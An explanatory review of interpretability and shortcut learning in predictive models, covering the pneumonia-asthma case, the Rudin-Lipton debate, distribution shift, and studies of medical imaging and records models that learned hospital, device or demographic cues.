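In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of death.

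Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

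Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it. A model trained on records from a hospital that gives them intensive care correctly predicts 5%. If the hospital then treats these patients as outpatients because of the prediction, 25% of them die. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the asthma case as an example of a model whose use would make its own predictions wrong. A random held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care. External validation would not reveal it either if the second hospital treated asthma patients the same way.

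The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by removing the asthma input, but they were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

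Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but they infer this from the rule-based model and report no direct test. A tester could have checked without access to a network's internals, by changing the asthma entry in otherwise identical records. However, the tester would need to know which inputs to change. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later used has 46 inputs, which are easy to test one at a time, but they form 1,035 pairs. An opaque model would therefore have made the asthma pattern harder to find, but not impossible.

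Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 curves and ten heat maps, few enough for a doctor to look at all of them. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the last two effects, although some of their models were readable. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care.

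Researchers disagree about the best repair. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes deleting the asthma term, which gives asthma patients an average risk, and calls this edit conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that retraining with an added feature closely correlated with asthma would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding such features may not be enough, because some lie on the path between the patient's condition and the outcome. Intensive care is also of little use as an input, because it begins after the decision the model is meant to inform.

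### What the case shows about accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared AUROC on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
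| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did about as well as the opaque ones. The pneumonia test set contains only about 470 deaths, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, and the exact ranking is uncertain. The table does not include a neural network, the type of model that the original project rejected.

These figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform under a shift. The pneumonia test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients. Researchers trained the readmission models on patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on patients from 2013, but at the same hospital. The figures also do not show that deleting the asthma term repaired the pneumonia model. The deletion would probably lower accuracy on the held-out patients, because the term was a correct predictor for them. To measure the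 benefit, researchers would need to know what happens to asthma patients who do not get intensive care, and withholding that care would be unethical.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients.

*Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a more recent study of a different question, suggests that the number of terms in a model may matter more than whether people can read it. The researchers fitted three kinds of model to asthma attacks among children in coastal Virginia. Sulphur dioxide appeared to protect against attacks in a linear model and a neural network, with relative risks of 0.90 and 0.83, an effect the researchers consider spurious. It disappeared in a sparse model, which keeps only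 a few terms (relative risk 0.99). They suspect that the sparse model attributed the effect to interactions between inputs, but could not explain why the neural network, which can also represent interactions, still showed it.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Part of the argument is that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict no better than much simpler, readable models when the data are tables with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, was about as accurate as a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts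 no arrest for everyone else.

Simpler models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

Rudin also distrusts explanations of opaque models. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation always matched the original, it could replace the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. It can also give similar predictions while using different variables. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that uses race might match it closely, although the original does not use race. If a correlation shift weakened the link between criminal history and race, the imitation would no longer match the original closely.

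Readability can also improve a model indirectly. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and retraining.

Rudin argues that accurate readable models should exist because many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one. But this also causes underspecification, so the readable model is not necessarily the most reliable one on other data. An expert can, however, inspect its rule and reject it before use.

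Lipton questioned some of these ideas two years before Rudin's paper. He points out that "interpretable" can mean that a person can work through the whole model, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. The training of linear models is clearly better understood than that of neural networks. But nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and to match a network's accuracy, a linear model may need inputs so heavily processed that they have no obvious meaning. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a very long list of rules.

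Even a single weight can be hard to interpret. Lipton notes that the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model has. For example, suppose vaccination cuts the risk of flu by a third in a group of 1,000 older people and in a group of 1,000 younger people.

| | Vaccinated | Risk if vaccinated | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 of 1,000 | 20% | 30% |
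| Younger people | 200 of 1,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Everyone | 1,000 of 2,000 | 16.8% | 10.8% |

A model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, because most vaccinated people are old. The weight is easy to read and correct for prediction in this population, but it would mislead anyone who took it as the effect of the vaccine. The model would also stop predicting well if younger people started getting vaccinated as often as older people.

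These points contradict Rudin less than they may seem to. Rudin asks for models with few terms or another structure suited to the problem, and does not claim that every linear model is readable. The sharper disagreement is about whether transparency reduces accuracy. Lipton warns that insisting on transparency could hold back better health care if opaque models predict more accurately. Rudin replies that no high-stakes application in many years of work has needed a fully opaque model. That is one researcher's experience, and much of it is with tabular data. For images, Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and are roughly as accurate as ordinary networks. A user can see which parts the network compared, but the similarity scores still come from a deep network.

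Publishing a rule can also cause a shift. Lipton gives the example of FICO, a US company that calculates credit scores with logistic regression, partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can improve their score by asking for higher credit limits, which does not make them more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score becomes a worse predictor. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only real improvements in creditworthiness, but that is hard to achieve when the inputs are only correlated with repayment.

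### When a linear model does better in a new place

A recent theorem gives conditions under which a simpler model does generalise better. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, suppose that the best possible prediction in each place is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part:

best prediction = ℓ(x) + g(x)

The linear part ℓ is the same in both places, while the nonlinear part is g_s in the training data and g_t in the new place. The flexible model has learned ℓ + g_s exactly, and the linear model has learned only ℓ. In the new place, apart from noise that no model can predict, their mean squared errors are

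linear model: mean of g_t²

flexible model: mean of (g_t − g_s)²

The linear model does better when

mean of (g_s × g_t) / mean of g_s² < 1/2

In the simplest case, the nonlinear pattern keeps its shape but shrinks to a fraction a of its original strength, so g_t = a × g_s. If the mean of g_s² is 1, the error is a² for the linear model and (1 − a)² for the flexible one. The table's last column shows a model that uses the pattern at half strength and has an error of (a − 0.5)².

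| Share of the pattern carried over | Linear model | Flexible model | Half-strength model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

When 30% of the pattern carries over, the linear model leaves out only a weak pattern, so its error is small, while the flexible model greatly overstates the pattern. When 70% carries over, the linear model has the large error and the flexible model the small one. In both cases the half-strength model is more accurate than the other two, which supports Lin and colleagues' advice to consider models of intermediate complexity. But a developer would need data from more than one place to know how much of the pattern carries over.

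With limited training data, both models also have estimation error. If V_F and V_L are the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and linear models, the threshold becomes

1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2 × mean of g_s²)

For example, if V_F is 0.3, V_L is 0.1 and the mean of g_s² is 1, the linear model does better whenever less than 60% of the pattern carries over. This version assumes that the estimation errors are, on average, unrelated to the patterns in the new place. Lin and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

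The theorem also assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both places, so it does not cover a hospital with older patients. It concerns numerical predictions and squared error, so classification needs a separate analysis. Most importantly, it assumes that only the nonlinear part can change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can learn a linear spurious correlation as easily as a flexible model can. In the pneumonia case, for example, the misleading pattern was a single weight on asthma. The rule in the earlier two-cue example was also linear, because it added up the evidence from the outline and the background.

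### Accuracy on shifted tables

Direct comparisons do not settle which kind of pattern is more likely to change in practice. In TableShift, no robust training method consistently beat standard tree models. Those models combine many trees and are opaque, so the result is not evidence in favour of readable models. It suggests, however, that developers should not expect special training to make up for a poor choice of model. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, in which machine learning did not consistently beat logistic regression at clinical prediction.

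Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable models on 216 real datasets. They count 16 models, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, although four methods appear in both lists. To simulate a shift in the yes-or-no tasks, they changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. In the numerical tasks, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest quarter, out of the training data and tested the models on it.

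For numerical outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model similar to that of Caruana and colleagues, ranked first on ordinary test data. It stayed in the top three under the shift, along with another additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Decision trees and a polynomial model (a linear model with added squares and products of the inputs) dropped in the ranking, while a sparse linear model held up better. The polynomial model's drop fits Lin and colleagues' argument that nonlinear patterns may not carry over. The decision trees may instead have dropped because a tree predicts averages of the outcomes in its training data, so it can never predict a value above the highest one in that data.

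Billa and colleagues found that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other models' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Properties of a dataset, such as its size or how well single columns separate the outcomes, did not reliably predict which model would do best, so a developer has to try several.

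The benchmark includes no opaque models, and its shifts change how often outcomes occur rather than how inputs correlate with them. A decisive experiment would train readable and opaque models on the same table with a known shortcut, tune them equally, and then reverse the shortcut's correlation with the outcome. Until researchers run many such experiments, there will be much stronger evidence that opacity hides failures than that it causes them.

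### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

Researchers might be able to predict a complex model's failures by studying its internals, without making the model readable. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each learned to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting.

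All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some networks accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule would, and others rejected nearly all of them. Another 18 used only the first bracket, although that rule would have failed on the original kind of string. The researchers suspect that these networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar strings.

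To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the components that set how much weight the network gives to each position in the string. Using only familiar strings, they searched for a head that consistently separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The method missed 32% of the networks that mostly followed that rule.

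Training settings were often more useful for prediction than attention heads. On networks left out of the fit, the network's depth, width and penalty on large weights gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. When the fit included no networks with the same combination of settings, the heads did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the settings.

The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues replaced the networks' attention with equal weights on all positions, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often and those with another type followed it more often. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 points on average, so an experiment limited to familiar data would have missed most of the effect. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which internal features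 that caused a language model's behaviour predicted its errors better than features that did not.

A second experiment used 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. Of the networks with a relevant attention head, 76% mostly followed the grammatically correct rule on new kinds of sentence. That is only somewhat higher than the share among all the networks, which the published figures imply was about 67%. Both experiments also depended on knowing the possible rules in advance and having many networks to compare, and a hospital with one purchased model can do neither.

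Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should meet the same standards as other scientific claims, including that they yield predictions that could be wrong. They cite an internal feature for refusing requests that researchers identified in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

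Lee and colleagues also explain how an internal feature can be as ambiguous as the training data. Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model may be using a masculine word because of the profession, which would be a bias. If it represents "male", the model may only be expressing a gender stated in the sentence. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would help distinguish the two, but more data of the same kind would not.

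## Studies of medical models at other hospitals and in patient groups

A hospital that cannot look inside a purchased model can still carry out an external validation by comparing the model's predictions for its own patients with their known diagnoses. It can repeat the comparison within each patient group, such as women and men or different age bands. Two useful measures are sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag.

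A lower score at the second hospital does not prove that the model learned a shortcut, because the drop could have several other causes, each of which needs its own check.

| Possible reason for the drop | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model uses a shortcut that fails at the new hospital | Change the suspected cue in the same images and see whether the answers change |
| The disease is more or less common there | Compare AUROC, and sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, which stay the same if only the frequency changes |
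| The hospitals label cases differently | Have the same experts relabel a sample from both |
| Some patients were in both the original training and test data, so the original score was too high | Split the original data by patient and repeat the test |
| The new patients are harder to diagnose | Train the same type of model on their data and see how well it does |

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

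Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

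| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital. The combined score was so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two.

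The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore overstates how much worse the model was at finding pneumonia there. Its Indiana score was slightly above its scores within NIH and Mount Sinai, and higher than those of the two models trained on a single hospital. But the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the 0.815 score runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To isolate the effect of the correlation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied.

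| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis, the better the model did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had so few cases that each difference in the last column is uncertain on its own, but the model scored lower there with all four unbalanced sets than with the balanced one. The correlation was planted, as in Waterbirds, but the X-rays were real and the hospitals had left the cue in the images.

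The model could identify the hospital partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A model trained at a single hospital can use a similar shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A random held-out set from Mount Sinai would contain the same link between scanner and disease.

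Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labels. At Mount Sinai, a program that processed radiologists' reports labelled an image positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other hospitals. Some of the difference may also come from the patients, since many at Mount Sinai were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues could not separate these causes, but either would let a network improve its score by recognising the hospital.

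### COVID-19 models trained on two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their models could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models in the same way and found that these models relied heavily on shortcuts.

Training sets usually took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. DeGrave and colleagues used 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 other images from NIH. A model could therefore identify the COVID-19 images from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the arrows that authors draw on published figures. The models lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on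 the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from the same region, also did badly on the first dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had just as large a gap. One of these was a logistic regression, but its inputs were features from a neural network, so it was not a readable model. The labels could also have caused the gap, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some patients with COVID-19 may have had normal X-rays. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

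Editing the images gave direct evidence of particular shortcuts. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between images with and without COVID-19, the predicted odds of the disease moved towards the group each marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

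Some shortcuts can still raise a model's score in external validation. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at two hospitals, a model trained at one that uses sex as a clue can keep part of its score at the other. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. Their evidence supports this as a judgement, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts common to both datasets.

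A model can also perform worse on other data from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. The second dataset ended in January 2022, 11 months after the first, but the periods overlap too much for time alone to explain the drop.

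Changing the definition of a positive case can show whether a model recognises COVID-19 or lung infection in general. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes such a test with patients from Leeds, using one version of the data with other kinds of pneumonia also labelled positive. A model that does better on this version is probably recognising pneumonia of any kind.

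### Collapsed lungs and the drains that treat them

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied a model that detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without one. An alert is most useful for patients without a drain, because many of them have not yet been treated.

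The drain may not explain the whole difference, since untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. Editing the drains out of the images would separate the two explanations. A test at another hospital might not, because doctors elsewhere use drains too. Zech and colleagues point out that shortcuts reflecting common medical practice can generalise well and still be of little clinical use. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was similar, because those records also reflected the care patients had received.

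More recent software has also performed differently on patients with medical devices. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) reports that, at its more sensitive setting, one system found 100% of lung opacities in images with devices and 96.7% in images without them. Doctors reading without the software found 78.4% and 90.2%, respectively. The software's results are only weak evidence that it treats devices as a sign of illness, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 17 cases with devices. With so few, missing one would lower sensitivity by six points.

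### Underdiagnosis by patient group

If a model wrongly labels an ill patient as healthy, that patient may wait longer for care. In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often models predicted "no finding" for patients who had at least one recorded disease. They trained networks on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined. Underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was even higher in some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

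Groups in which the models missed more illness tended to have fewer false alarms. The models were therefore more likely to label these patients healthy, not just less accurate for them.

This pattern could arise without any fault in the images if disease is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 60% of patients in one group are ill and 30% in another, and a faint shadow is twice as common among ill patients as among healthy ones in both groups. Seeing the shadow then doubles the odds of illness, from 1.5 to 3 in the first group (a probability of 75%) and from 0.43 to 0.86 in the second (46%). A model that infers the group from the X-ray, calculates these probabilities correctly and flags everyone above 50% will catch the ill patients with faint shadows in the first group and miss them in the second.

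The missed patients still come to harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is disease frequency, a lower threshold would find more ill patients in the second group but would also cause more false alarms. If the model has learned poorly what disease looks like in that group, it needs better training data.

Label errors could make the measured gap too large or too small. Programs extracted most of the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook more disease in one group, the patients they miss are labelled healthy, and a model that misses them too is scored as correct.

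### Whether fairness carries over to a new hospital

A developer can reduce differences in error rates between groups at the hospital that supplied the training data. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these reductions persist when the model is used at other sites. They used mainly chest X-rays, along with skin and eye images. Models with small gaps between groups at the original site did not reliably have small gaps at new sites.

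A model tuned to have equal error rates across groups at one hospital need not have equal error rates at another. The gap at the new hospital equals the gap at the old one plus the difference between the groups in how much their error rates change, and tuning at the first hospital affects only the original gap. For example, if two groups both have an error rate of 10% at the first hospital, and the rates rise to 14% and 22% at the second, the gap grows from zero to eight percentage points.

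Yang and colleagues also found that models whose internal representations contained less information about age, race and sex were often fairer at new hospitals. A developer can measure how much of this information a model contains without data from the new hospital, for example by training a simple classifier to predict a patient's sex from the model's features. The finding is a tendency across many models, so it can help developers choose between them but does not guarantee that a particular model will be fair. Removing the information can also do harm if a disease looks different in different groups.

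Medical foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections and then adapt to many tasks, still contain demographic information. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) examined seven pretrained image models, including two built for medicine, on chest X-rays from one US collection, and four of them on a second. They ran 13 detection methods on each model's features and counted how many found traces of sex, age or race. On the first collection, six to eight methods detected sex for each model.

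Those counts overstate the evidence. Three of the methods always raised an alarm on artificial data that contained no such information. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex on the first collection and two or three on the second. For every model, the individual methods also gave identical results for age and race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the coarseness of a yes-or-no count. One of the 13 methods compares error rates between groups, but the main results are counts of alarms, so a hospital would still have to measure how often a diagnostic model misses disease in each group.

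### Sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic images

Photoacoustic imaging sends light into the body and records the sound the tissue gives off in response. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) used photoacoustic images of calf muscle from 147 people to diagnose peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. A network predicted sex from the images with an AUROC of 0.75, almost as high as the 0.79 for detecting the disease.

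The researchers varied how strongly sex was correlated with disease in the training data. Each training set had 24 men and 24 women, and half of the 48 people were ill. In the balanced set, half of each sex was ill. In the most extreme set, all the men were ill and all the women were healthy. Because the overall frequency of disease was the same in every set, it cannot explain the differences in results.

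The AUROC of the model trained on the extreme set was 0.21 lower on balanced test data than on test data with the same correlation as its training set. The model trained on balanced data did about equally well on every mix. Models trained with stronger correlations also tended to miss more disease relative to false alarms in women than in men.

Knopp and colleagues also looked for evidence of a shortcut in the networks' internal features. In a summary of these features, the distance between men and women was 6.2 after training on the extreme set and 2.1 after balanced training, while the distance between ill and healthy people hardly changed. They also kept the disease model's features and retrained only its final layer to predict sex, and it reached an AUROC of 0.74. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the disease model had trained on balanced data and features from general pretraining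 might have worked equally well.

Each test used only 24 people, which is too few for precise figures. The confidence interval for detecting sex runs from 0.52 to 0.94. The direction of the effect is credible because it matches the results of the planted-correlation experiments on larger datasets, but the figure of 0.21 could be quite different in another sample.

### An opioid model moved to US veterans

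Correlation shifts also affect models of medical records. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) studied a model, trained on Stanford patients, that predicts who will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. They tested it on 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers. Prolonged opioid use occurred in 34.3% of these patients, compared with 14.7% of those at Stanford.

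| Model | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at Stanford | Stanford patients | 0.74 |
| Trained at Stanford | Veterans | 0.70 |
| Retrained on veterans | Veterans | 0.82 |

The imported model's AUROC fell from 0.74 for the Stanford patients to 0.70 for the veterans, but retraining raised it to 0.82. The veterans were therefore not harder to predict, and the imported model scored 0.12 below what the same type of model could reach. A tester who compared only the two hospitals would have put the loss at just 0.04. The higher frequency of prolonged use cannot by itself explain a drop in AUROC.

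The main model was a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak inputs, not an opaque neural network. Boosted trees, which are opaque, had differences between groups similar to the regression's by race, diabetes and earlier opioid use. Their differences were larger by sex and obesity, and smaller by ethnicity and depression. Replacing one model with the other would not have removed the disparities.

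The imported model had its lowest AUROC, 0.63, among veterans who had taken opioids before surgery, compared with 0.68 among those who had not. Both are below the overall AUROC of 0.70, which can happen when part of a model's overall score comes from distinguishing between the groups. The differences by ethnicity and depression were only 0.01 or 0.02.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues also asked whether using the model would do more good than harm, using a measure called net benefit. At a threshold t, it is

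(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. With a threshold of 20%, for example, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correctly flagged patient. A useful model must have a higher net benefit than treating everyone and than treating no one.

The paper reports that the model became useful at a threshold of about 50% for patients with earlier opioid use, compared with about 20% in the general cohort, and treats this as a fairness issue. Much of the difference follows from how common the outcome is in each group. The net benefit of treating everyone falls to zero where the threshold equals the outcome's frequency, so in a group where half the patients become prolonged users, that point is 50% for any model. The low AUROC and poor calibration in patients with earlier opioid use are better evidence of a fault.

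### The same patients in training and test data

A model can appear to fail at a new hospital because its original test score was inflated. If a patient has several images, a random split can put some in the training data and others in the test data. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. This is a particular danger with images of the retina, where the pattern of blood vessels is as distinctive as a fingerprint.

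Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, measured how much patient overlap between training and test data raised the score of a model that screens for 15 conditions. They had no complete list of which images belonged to the same person, so they matched images by their blood vessels and kept each matching group entirely in one set or the other. The mean AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.934. They probably missed some matches, especially where a cataract hid the vessels, so 0.934 may still be slightly too high.

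Separating patients does not remove every shortcut. For three rare conditions, including signs of lupus and of high blood pressure, all the training images seem to have come from one network of clinics that used particular cameras, so a new patient from that network would be photographed with the same cameras. Vasilev and colleagues masked the edges of the pictures to remove logos and other marks, but differences in colour or sharpness could remain. On 68 cases from a clinic, the model's overall accuracy was 64.7% (confidence interval 52.9% to 76.5%). Accuracy is not comparable with AUROC, and 68 cases are too few to identify the cause of the errors.

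### Reports about gaps in the data

Groups missing from a dataset are a warning sign, but counting them does not measure a model's error rate. In September 2026 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published Schroeder's *AI in Medicine* (2026), whose full title describes such AI as accurate "but not for everyone". The institute's magazine carried Hartmann's *Präzise – nur nicht für alle* (2026), a German-language interview with the researchers Dana Mahr and Nora Weinberger. The study they describe reviewed 31 papers about digital twins of patients, which are computer models of individuals for trying out treatments.

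More than a third of the papers did not mention sex or gender, and only two built it into their design. The review is evidence that developers give the subject little attention, but it did not test whether digital twins work less well for women. Mahr and Weinberger also say that diagnostic AI recognises the symptoms of women and non-white people less reliably, but they give no figures in the interview. Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) reports a study that found considerable gaps in databases of skin images, but this finding concerns the training material rather than the errors of a particular model.

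The interview gives one example of a fault that better sampling of patients would not fix. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are systematically too high for Black patients. A model that uses those readings has inaccurate inputs, however many Black patients its training data include.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that an AI system can help patients comes from a randomised Swedish trial, reported by Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, and most low-scoring mammograms went to one radiologist instead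 of two.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355), with no more false alarms. The totals include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Most of the improvement came from finding 76 more cancers at screening. The AI group also had 11 fewer interval cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have grown slowly and never caused harm. Results from later screening rounds would help to show how many.

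Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density (dense tissue can hide a tumour). These comparisons are much less precise than the overall one. If four levels of density each had a quarter of the cancers, the difference in sensitivity at any one level would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, almost twice the overall gain of 6.7.

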